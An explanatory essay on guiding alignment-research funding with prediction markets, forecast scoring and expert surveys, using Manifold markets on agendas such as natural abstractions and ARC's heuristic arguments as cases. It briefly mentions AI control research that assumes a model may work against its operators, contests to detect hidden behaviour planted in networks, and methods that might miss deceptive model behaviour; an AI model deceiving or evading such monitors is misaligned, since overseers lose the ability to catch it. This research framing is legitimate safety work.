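# Using prediction markets and forecasts to choose between alignment research agendas

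## What a funder of alignment research has to decide

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. No one has a reliable method yet, and researchers disagree about how to find one. Much of their work belongs to a research agenda, which is a sustained line of work, larger than a single project or paper, with its own problem, methods and idea of success. Funders have to choose between agendas years before anyone can tell which were worth the money, and researchers face the same choice about what to work on. One proposal is to guide the choice with forecasts from betting markets, surveys of experts or AI systems that predict research results.

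The agendas have little in common. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its operators, and look for monitoring and restrictions that would still prevent serious harm. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, pays for research in category theory and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Other researchers study the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds end up sorting the world into the same concepts. If it is true, human concepts would be easier to find inside a neural network. A control experiment can show within months what share of attacks a monitor caught, but research on the natural abstraction hypothesis may take many years to produce useful results, if it ever does.

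### How money and people are allocated now

A small number of grantmakers decide where most of the money for alignment research goes. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking put its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. These totals cover more than alignment research, but they include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving meant to scale up rigorous alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a pioneer of AI control.

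Coefficient Giving makes grant decisions quickly. A typical grant needs active sign-off from one person besides its main investigator, and the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It says staff time is its main constraint. A forecasting method that took months, or that needed hours of a grantmaker's attention for each question, would be hard to fit into this process.

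Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders and what each expects to give in 2026. The figures total about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice, and Coefficient Giving accounts for somewhat over half. The OpenAI Foundation is second at $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is third at $200 million. Several of the bigger funders find their grants mainly through their own research and accept few or no applications, so they decide much of what to fund from their own view of the field, before any proposal exists.

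The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more formal procedure. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators. Each drew up a marginal utility function for every application, estimating how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then cycled through the evaluators, allocating each one's money according to that person's functions. The evaluators discussed the outcome, revised their functions and ran the simulation again, while Tallinn set similar functions for how far to defer to each of them. The round recommended $34.33 million in funding.

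Informed evaluators can reach very different recommendations through such a process. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, three evaluators in a track concerned with freedom recommended $1,561,000, while the six evaluators in the main track recommended $46,000. Turn-taking may explain part of the gap, since an evaluator has less reason to fund what a colleague has already covered, but it doesn't obviously explain all of it. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform on which several funders can defer to a shared pool of evaluators, builds on the same procedure and decided its first round of grants in autumn 2026.

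AI laboratories set the priorities of their own safety teams, and some also influence what outside researchers work on. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The announcement listed directions the company found promising, including training a model to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. Researchers choose where to spend their careers, which limits what funders can achieve with money. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

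### The value of the next dollar

A funder with money left to give wants to know where it would add the most. Write *p(x)* for an agenda's probability of success when it has *x* dollars, and *V* for the value of that success. A further grant of *d* dollars then has the expected value

[*p(x + d)* − *p(x)*] × *V*

or, in words, the change in the probability of success times the value of success. Dividing by *d* gives the value per dollar, which is the figure to compare across agendas.

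The agenda most likely to succeed need not come out ahead. Suppose a funder has $10 million and three candidates, with value in arbitrary units:

| Agenda | Chance of success now | Chance with $10 million more | Value of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 60% | 61% | 100 | 1 |
| Neglected | 5% | 8% | 100 | 3 |
| Long shot | 1% | 2% | 500 | 5 |

The best agenda to fund is the one whose expected value the grant would raise most. The popular agenda will probably succeed whatever this funder does, and the grant raises its chance of success by only one percentage point. The long shot will almost certainly fail even with the grant, but it is still the best use of the money. Multiplying each agenda's chance of success with the grant by its value gives 61 for the popular agenda, 10 for the long shot and 8 for the neglected agenda, which ranks the popular agenda first when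 it should be last.

Grantmakers already reason like this. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), a defence of giving part-time grantmakers their own budgets, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. The curves in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process also apply the formula, but they combine chance and value into a single number, so if a grant disappoints, nobody can tell from the curve whether the evaluator misjudged the chance or the value.

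A funder filling in the formula has to account for other agendas, other funders and timing. If two agendas would solve the same problem, each is worth only what its success would add, given that the other may also succeed. If a larger funder would have paid for the work anyway, the grant barely changes the agenda's chances and in effect frees money for whatever the larger funder supports next. Coefficient Giving holds that resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand.

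An ordinary forecast that an agenda will succeed gives only *p(x)*, at whatever level of funding the forecasters expect. A funder who used only that column of the table would choose the popular agenda. The funder needs two forecasts, one with the grant and one without. Decision markets are meant to provide both by running a separate market for each option, though the difference between the markets' prices can mislead. No forecast determines *V* by itself, since people who agree on every probability may still disagree about how much a given success would matter.

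### Forecasts and how to score them

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) gives the example of a contract that pays $10 if it rains on Monday. A price of $3.20 corresponds to a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

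In a survey forecast, the organiser asks people for their probabilities instead of having them trade, then combines the answers, often by taking the mean or the median. If three researchers give an agenda chances of 20%, 30% and 70% of achieving some result, the mean is 40% and the median is 30%, so the choice of average can matter to a funder.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 of every 100 events they rate at 70% occur. But a well-calibrated forecaster may not help a funder choose between agendas. If one agenda in ten succeeds, a forecaster who gives every agenda a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the funder still can't tell which ones are more likely to succeed.

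The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A score below 0.25 doesn't prove that a forecaster can tell which agendas are more likely to succeed, because if a tenth of agendas succeed, giving every agenda a 10% chance scores 0.09.

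AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well a forecaster ranks agendas. It is the chance that the forecaster rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a forecaster might give 80% and 40% to two agendas that succeeded, and 60% and 20% to two that failed. Three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Dividing all four forecasts by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but worsen the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.44. That might not matter to a funder who only wants a shortlist, but a funder who puts the probabilities into the formula would see every expected gain shrink tenfold and might reject a good grant.

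### From betting on science to betting on agendas

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, wrote the 1990 paper because he thought academia rewarded researchers more for telling a good story than for being right. He proposed "idea futures", a market in which anyone could bet on disputed scientific questions. A panel of judges would eventually settle the bets, and until then the current odds would serve as the public measure of expert opinion. In such a market, Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed for decades, could have offered bets at odds that implied a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to let that figure stand or bet money to lower it.

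Hanson also meant the markets to fund research, and gave an invented example. A foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. It subsidises a betting market on the answer instead of choosing a laboratory or method to fund. The market settles at about a 5% chance that the mass is above a certain threshold. A laboratory estimates that it could test this for roughly $300,000 over three years. It does so in secret and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, while the market is still at 4%. It bets against the high mass, publishes its result, and begins to sell once the price has dropped to 0.7%. The trades bring in $400,000, more than the research cost.

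Unlike the foundation in this story, a funder of alignment research often does not know what it wants to find out, or knows it only vaguely, such as whether an approach will matter for systems that do not exist yet. In a 1995 reply to critics, Hanson compared a subsidised market to a prize for information. Like a prize, it requires less expertise and monitoring from the patron than peer review does, but more commitment in advance about what will count as a valuable contribution. He was confident that such markets could induce relevant research, but he called it an open question whether they would be cost-effective after paying for people to word the questions, judge them and keep track of prices.

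The idea reached working scientists slowly. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), drawing on the journalist Ed Yong, describes one way it spread: the economist Anna Dreber was in a bar, doubting a psychology finding, when her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper. Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later ran a market on which psychology studies would fail when other teams repeated them.

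Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that only an experiment can produce real information about a hypothesis. Few traders will have run one, so they trade on opinion. Hanson's imaginary laboratory partly answers this, since a large enough subsidy pays somebody to do the experiment, but a market with little money in it gives no one a reason to run one. The objection is weaker against a funder's use of forecasts, because grantmakers already act on opinion about work that nobody has done yet. They need to know whether a market or a survey pools that opinion better than a conversation among a few colleagues.

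By 2022, forecasting sites carried many questions about AI. In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) described searching Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market, for markets that would help him decide what to work on. He found many questions about capability timelines, meaning how soon AI systems will have particular abilities, but timelines had little bearing on his daily decisions. He reported that other sites were much the same.

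His own questions were of a different kind. He asked which recent papers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, would look correct and valuable in a year or two. He asked whether infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses is exactly right, would prove useful for real systems or become irrelevant to them, and what evidence would turn up for or against the natural abstraction hypothesis. He also asked whether someone would prove a certain conjecture, and whether anyone else would do it if he worked on something else. That last question is the funder's formula applied to one person's time, since it concerns the difference his effort makes, not only the chance of success.

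Wentworth reduced the list to what he, or someone whose judgement he found informative, would in hindsight wish he had paid more attention to or dropped sooner. He advised anyone opening a market to picture a researcher's or grantmaker's working day and ask which predictions would be most valuable to that person. In the discussion below the post, the defence of its thesis was that alignment markets mainly lacked relevant questions, and that the quality of the answers might become the limit later. Another suggestion there was to write down questions such as how important an agenda will seem in a few years, promise to answer them honestly when the time comes, and let people bet on the answers. By 20 October 2022 one reader had opened markets along these lines.

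## Writing questions about a research agenda that can be settled

The reader who opened those markets, tailcalled, first had to write resolution criteria, which state what would count as a yes, who will check, and when. Nobody can bet on whether an agenda is promising without such criteria, and they determine what the price means. Question writers have mostly relied on four kinds of evidence that an agenda succeeded: the later opinion of a named judge, a technical milestone, a publication measure such as citations, and use of the work by outsiders.

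### A judge's later opinion

Each of tailcalled's four markets asked whether tailcalled, as the judge, would think a research programme had achieved "something important" by 20 October 2026, four years after the markets opened. The programmes were natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism, shard theory (the view that training gives an AI many small drives, each triggered by particular situations, instead of one overall goal) and brain-like AGI (research on how to make an artificial general intelligence safe if it works on the same principles as the human brain).

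The verdict in *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved* would depend on whether there had been any important good results since the market opened. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled would probably consult respected researchers such as John Wentworth or Steven Byrnes. Natural abstractions is Wentworth's own programme and brain-like AGI is Byrnes's, so each might have advised on his own work. tailcalled also admitted to starting with the opinion that natural abstractions had produced no real news for about half a year and seemed stuck.

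A judge can give credit for a result that nobody had imagined when the market opened, which no list of criteria can do. But traders end up forecasting the judge's opinion. One trader considered betting up to 50,000 units of Manifold's play money on NO, but first wanted to ask the judge, tailcalled, how they currently felt about the programme.

Another trader asked whether it would count as an achievement of natural abstractions if Wentworth's research led him to decide that some other approach was better. tailcalled answered that pointing to a good new direction would count, but an unrelated pivot might not, and that the researcher would probably be asked whether the programme had prompted the change. The programme's boundaries are unclear even without a pivot. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a catalogue of alignment research, lists several related ideas, including the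 Platonic representation hypothesis that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. In *The Plan*, his 2025 account of the work, Wentworth accepts that progress on one part of it would probably pass for interpretability research. If an interpretability team that had never read Wentworth found strong evidence of shared concepts, the judge would have to decide whether to count that as an achievement of natural abstractions.

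The natural abstractions market stood at 27% in a 2024 snapshot. By June 2026 it had fallen to 13%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a copy of tailcalled's list of markets. Brain-like AGI was at 22%, shard theory at 14% and infra-Bayesianism at 10%, and none of the four markets had more than 31 traders. The fall could have happened without anyone losing faith in natural abstractions, because an event with a fixed deadline becomes less likely as time runs out. If important results arrive at a steady rate, a 27% chance over two years implies about a 5% chance in the last four months. The June price was higher, so traders may have expected tailcalled to find something important in existing work. The deadline has passed, but it isn't clear how tailcalled settled the markets, or whether all four have been settled.

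A yes-or-no question is a poor fit when the verdict may be close. Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should* was a market on whether that problem deserved more of the field's researchers than any other. The creator ruled NO but called the question very hard to resolve. NO described the creator's view only marginally better than YES, yet everyone still holding YES lost their stake. A score out of ten would have recorded how close the verdict was.

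A more eminent judge doesn't help much if that person hasn't agreed to rule on the question. Manifold's *Will a large-scale, Eliezer-Yudkowsky-approved AI alignment project be funded before 2025?* depended on the approval of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Traders argued over whether $3 billion for a particular project would count. One answer was no, because Yudkowsky seemed to be calling for more serious attempts in general and hadn't said that this one had a real chance of working. Another trader found it ridiculous that the market could resolve NO even if someone gave Yudkowsky a billion dollars.

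In *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) described a market in which traders predicted which interventions in pregnancy he would rate as most promising after reading the research. When he had read most of it, he found that the market ranked some interventions near the top that he would rank near the bottom. He blamed the low stakes, because traders wouldn't do 20 hours of research to win a little play money. The market also saved him no work, because he still had to finish the review to settle it. The usual solution to this last problem is to open markets on many topics, review one at random and refund the bets on the others. A funder could do the same with fifty agendas and have a judge assess five chosen at random.

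Researchers can try to game such a question by winning over the judge, and a judge who trades can rule in favour of their own bet. Judges being too kind may be a more common problem. Alexander thought the biggest risk in a related kind of market was a judge too polite to say in public that something wasn't worth their attention. In a field as small as alignment, the judge will often know the people whose last four years of work they are judging.

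### Technical milestones

Any competent person can check a technical milestone, such as a proof or a test score, without relying on a judge's opinion, but traders can still dispute whether the result matches the question. Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic be able to* was about whether a model could extend arithmetic to numbers much longer than those in its training data. In January 2026 the creator decided that reasoning models were eligible, tested Claude Opus on 100-digit arithmetic and resolved the question YES. But the question also required that the model had never trained on such long numbers, and no test of its answers can establish that.

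Manifold also has an interpretability question, due at the end of 2026, on whether researchers will understand anything inside a language model beyond the simple steps that older AI could also manage, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in France. In January 2025, after some traders had already bought, the creator added talking like a person as an example of the kind of ability at issue.

Seemingly minor details of a test can decide how a question resolves. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe in words what another model's internal activity represents. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who took small models with a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines and trained oracles from them. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but detected the other. A question about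 whether oracles can detect a hidden fixation could therefore resolve either way, depending on which model the testers started from. Someone writing the question before this experiment might not have thought to specify the starting model.

Teams can game a milestone by tuning a method to the test, or by trying many models and reporting the one on which it worked. Competitions make this harder, because the organisers choose the test and score the entries. *Esben Kran's Shortform* announced a set of markets on such contests, including the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which entrants look for hidden behaviour planted in neural networks. The result of a contest is easy to settle, but it covers one method on one task, which is much narrower than a research agenda.

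### Two markets with lists of breakthroughs

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had a deadline of the end of 2026 and attracted 163 traders, far more than any of tailcalled's four markets. The creator wanted a breakthrough about as significant for alignment as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, had been for deep learning. One example was finding the circuit that GPT-3 uses for addition and editing the model so that it makes specific mistakes. Another was solving polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. Other results could qualify if the creator recognised them as breakthroughs.

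Traders questioned how large an advance had to be to count. One called the comparison with the transformer a very high standard, and expected the team to describe at least one advance as extremely important even though it fell well short of that standard. Another expected the addition circuit to impress interpretability researchers without persuading the wider alignment community that it was a breakthrough. OpenAI also had some influence over how the question resolved, because an official announcement with a demonstration would have been enough even if the company kept the technical details secret.

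These disputes turned out not to matter, because the question would also resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the market resolved NO on 17 May, more than two and a half years early. The outcome depended on the team's survival, so traders who bet on NO because they thought the research was hopeless were paid for a different reason. A listed breakthrough by former team members at another company would not have counted. The clause would suit a funder deciding whether to back that team, but a funder comparing agendas needs a question that still covers the research after the researchers change employers. Somebody must then decide which later work belongs to the agenda.

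Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is about the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, but has no such clause. A heuristic argument is convincing but is not a proof, and ARC hopes that a formal version could explain why a model makes a prediction. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because a person will be smiling or because someone will tamper with the camera, and the prediction looks the same in both cases.

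The market lists five routes to YES:

- a broadly applicable technique for telling such cases apart
- a state-of-the-art way to verify machine-learning models
- a successful formal theory that a large AI laboratory publicly calls central to some of its research
- an advance that grows out of the agenda's failure
- a public statement by Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, that the research substantially advanced alignment

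This question combines milestones, adoption and a judge's opinion, and the fourth route partly settles in advance how to treat pivots. But the price of 26%, set by five traders, doesn't show which route they expected. Five independent routes with a 6% chance each would give almost the same figure (1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%), and so would a 26% chance that Christiano comments favorably with no chance of the other routes.

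The criteria can also conflict. The question resolves NO if the agenda succeeds mathematically but people don't consider it directly applicable or central to alignment. Christiano could still declare it a substantial advance, and the criteria don't specify which rule takes precedence. He also now has a stake in the answer. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announces his return as executive director and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. A funder who treated the price as independent evidence would be relying partly on the grantee's assessment of its own work, even though there is no reason to think Christiano would slant his statements for a play-money market.

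### Publications and adoption

Questions about publication measures are the easiest to settle, because websites keep the counts. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* used forum upvotes, preprints, conference acceptances and citations to measure the success of research projects. These measures show how much attention a project gets from other researchers, often within a year or two. Many people will dispute what a citation count is worth, even if few dispute the count itself. Authors can raise it by citing themselves, splitting one paper into several or choosing a fashionable topic.

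One commenter feared that setting targets for upvotes on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, would encourage people to exploit its voting system. Geodesic replied that its mentors and students gained nothing unusual from a popular post, and that using several measures kept any single measure from dominating. Traders who bet on a high score might want to push a post's score up, but others would have bet on a low one.

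That mostly answers the worry about cheating. Even if everyone is honest, a funder who picks the projects with the highest predicted upvotes will tend to get projects that make popular posts. Geodesic thought this effect would be small with so few ideas to choose from. It would be larger for a funder choosing from the whole field, where more projects would be popular but useless.

Waiting before counting the votes gives fashions time to fade. LessWrong runs an Annual Review in which users select the best posts of an earlier year, and the site has markets on which posts will reach the top fifty. In a list of these markets on Accrue, a 2023 paper on AI control stood at 95%, and an alignment proposal called self-other overlap at 11%. But *My Clients, The Liars*, an essay about criminal defence, reached 85%. Users vote for good posts, so their ranking is only loosely related to what would help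 alignment.

Adoption by outsiders is closer to what a funder wants from applied research. If an AI company uses a monitoring method on its own systems, people with no stake in the agenda have found it worth using. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, has used adoption questions. But outsiders often don't know which methods a company uses. Alexander noticed a similar problem in a market on whether Covid came from a laboratory that would resolve based on what two public health agencies claimed. Its price reflected both the chance that the theory was true and the chance that the agencies would endorse it. Similarly, the answer to an adoption question depends on both how useful the method is and how willing the company is to talk about its safety work. A company can also announce that it has adopted a method it barely uses.

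### Four questions about one agenda

ARC's current research shows how much the answers can differ. *Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal than the one in the Manifold market. ARC wants to estimate how often a neural network will behave in a certain way by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* treats this as the present goal of the same agenda. This work is also a form of interpretability, and the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the idea as a possible formal definition of that field.

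Random testing is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see a catastrophe. Someone who knew the three conditions and that they were independent could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

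Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. ARC conjectures that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network can match this error in about the same time. The first version of the conjecture had a loophole that question writers also have to watch for, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the estimates to be accurate on average across randomly chosen questions about the network. The estimates must also be "mechanistic", meaning that the algorithm deduces them from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on its researchers' sense of what qualifies.

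The agenda has had some success on simple networks with random weights. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an algorithm using as much compute as *N* random samples sometimes estimated, to within 30%, probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*. ARC also used its estimates to train a network, but this did not beat ordinary training.

A funder thinking about supporting this work could ask four questions, all with a deadline at the end of 2028:

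- Judge: will a majority of three named researchers from outside ARC think the work has produced an important result for alignment?
- Milestone: will someone publish a mechanistic method that beats random sampling, with equal computing time, at estimating how often a trained language model shows 100 rare behaviours that an outside team picks after the method is final?
- Publication: will a paper on the method appear at a leading machine-learning conference and receive 50 citations?
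- Adoption: will an AI company report that it used such an estimate in deciding whether to release a model?

The table gives plausible answers in four invented futures.

| What happens by the end of 2028 | Judge | Milestone | Publication | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory of random networks flourishes but never extends to trained ones | No | No | Yes | No |
| ARC proves that its conjecture is false | Yes | No | Yes | No |
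| A method passes the test but misses the deceptive behaviour that matters most | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company makes the method work on its own models and tells nobody | No | No | No | No |

A disproof could be very useful to a funder, since it would free good researchers for other work, but the milestone question would resolve the same way as it would after two years without progress. In the last row, the agenda has achieved its stated goals, but every question resolves NO.

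The milestone question is the most precise of the four, but the funder cares about those 100 behaviours only as stand-ins for the behaviours of future systems. The judge question is much closer to what the funder wants to know, but it gives traders much more to argue about. Vague wording also attracts people who exploit it. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes traders who spot an ambiguity, buy the side with the higher payout without asking for clarification, and plan to demand that the market be cancelled if the ruling goes against them.

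### Questions that outlast a grant

Redwood Research's latest grant from Coefficient Giving covers two years, while tailcalled's questions took four. A funder on the shorter cycle would have to renew or end its support before learning whether the forecasts were accurate. Even after four years, four results might be too few to judge the forecasts. If the June 2026 prices on tailcalled's questions were correct and the programmes were independent, there was a 53% chance that all four would resolve NO. That would make it impossible to calculate an AUC for the traders, which requires at least one success.

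One remedy is to ask many questions about each agenda. In the discussion of *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, tailcalled was advised to ask also how tractable each agenda would seem, how useful it would have been for later work and how far its ways of thinking would spread, and to consider the importance of subproblems. tailcalled agreed in principle, but Manifold allowed only five free markets. Asking more questions also spreads the same few traders across more markets, and the funder still has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Averaging the answers doesn't remove an error that the questions share, so if upvotes, citations and adoption all favour fashionable work, their average will too.

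Panels can make a resolution depend less on one person's opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares how two large prediction platforms settle unclear cases. Kalshi has a staff member with good judgement decide. Polymarket has the owners of a cryptocurrency vote and confiscates the stakes of those who vote for the losing side, so each voter tries to pick the side that others will pick. This works when the true answer is the obvious one to agree on. There would be no such obvious answer to whether shard theory has been important, so voters might go by its reputation at the time.

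A small expert panel would avoid this, but most people qualified to sit on one already work on or fund an agenda. The panel's rulings would also depend heavily on who its members were, as the split among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators suggests. Members would need to read years of research before ruling, which makes Alexander's method of judging a random few more attractive.

Funders could instead write a series of short-term questions that lead towards the distant goal. They could base one on Christiano's ambitious goals for ARC. ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, do the same for models trained on real-world data, and then use the explanations to answer questions that random sampling can't. He thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

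An early step is informative only to the extent that a doomed agenda would miss it. Take Christiano's 10% as a starting point, and suppose ARC has a 90% chance of reaching the first step within a year if the agenda will eventually succeed, and a 60% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, reaching the step raises the chance of eventual success to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

while missing it lowers the chance to about 3%. With numbers like these, the first step gives a funder a good reason to drop an agenda that misses it but only a weak reason to favour one that reaches it. Researchers who know that their renewal depends on a step may also put their effort into that step at the expense of the goal.

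A chain of questions also depends on researchers keeping to their plan. One way for the Manifold market on ARC to resolve YES was through a technique for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. ARC now lists that technique as an optional part of its plan. A chain built around it would have recorded ARC as missing steps that were no longer a priority.

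## Surveys and structured expert elicitation

The simplest way for a funder to answer a question about an agenda is to ask researchers. In a priorities survey, researchers rate or rank areas of work, and nobody checks their ratings against later events. In a probability survey, they estimate the chance of a stated event, so the organiser can average the estimates immediately and score them once the outcome is known. Structured elicitation follows a fixed procedure in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again before the organiser combines their numbers. It takes the most time of the three methods. Recent attempts to rank AI safety research have mostly been priorities surveys.

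### Ratings of research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written key papers in those areas, and 53 replied. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score out of 25.

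| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
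| 32 | Debate between AI systems, with a human judge | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 39 | Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| 60 | Tracing features and circuits inside networks | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Tests for dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked second, and tests for deception ranked third. Nine of the top fifteen areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, and the theory of deep learning ranked last.

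The tractability question is close to what a funder wants to know, because it concerns what an additional grant would change. But agreement with a statement doesn't measure the size of the change. A researcher who is certain that one area will make a modest advance should strongly agree, while one who sees a 5% chance that another area will solve the whole problem should probably disagree, even if the second area is the better one to fund. The two-year limit also counts against slow work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

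The top of the ranking is based on ratings from very few people. Only three rated the importance of the first-ranked area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have fallen to sixth. Another 29 areas, including tests of how well AI can automate AI research, received too few ratings to be ranked.

Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check. They hoped that having everyone rate familiar areas would make any bias more uniform. A uniform bias would raise all the scores without changing their order much. Not everyone favoured their own field, since the three people who rated research on optimisation and loss landscapes, a branch of deep learning theory, gave it an average of 2 for importance. But if theorists judge their own work more harshly than people who build evaluations judge theirs, the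 ranking partly reflects that difference.

Raters agreed most on finding hidden capabilities, where the ratings had an average variance of 0.29, and least on building verifiable and robust AI architectures, where it was 2.80. Tracing features and circuits was the second most divisive area, so its middling importance score of 3.43 averages ratings from people who thought it vital and people who thought it nearly worthless. A funder looking for long shots might learn more from that split than from the average.

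Some of the disagreement may be about what alignment means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argue that a realistic intervention can advance one kind of alignment while setting back another. They attribute the conflict to different views of the threat and different values. Two respondents could therefore agree on what a research area will achieve and still give its importance opposite ratings, in which case the average would not represent either respondent's view.

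### How the scoring and the sample shape a ranking

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked 68 projects in AI security, a neighbouring field that includes protecting models from theft and containing AI agents. Fourteen workshop participants rated importance, seven other experts rated the effort required, and researchers counted the existing efforts on each project. The formula was

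cost-effectiveness = average importance / [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

The last term roughly accounts for how neglected a project is. If three groups are already working on it, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. The resulting ranking differed greatly from one based on importance alone, and only two priorities appeared in both top tens. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, while an online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

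Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. Suppose ten people all give one project a 4, while another project gets two 5s and eight 2s. The first project has the higher average on the original scale (4 to 2.6), but the second does after the conversion (20 to 10). Steep scales make sense if a few projects matter far more than the rest, but they also let a couple of enthusiasts outvote everyone else.

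Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and helped design the method. Specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclosed the conflict and had independent reviewers check the method for features that could favour them. The scores came from outside experts, but few of those invited took part. Only five of 30 agreed to the interviews that shaped the initial list, and about 20 invitations produced the seven effort ratings.

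Who gets invited matters even more when the sample comes from a single event. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy and policy came top. They may still consider technical research valuable, since the question was about where to add resources. Respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more.

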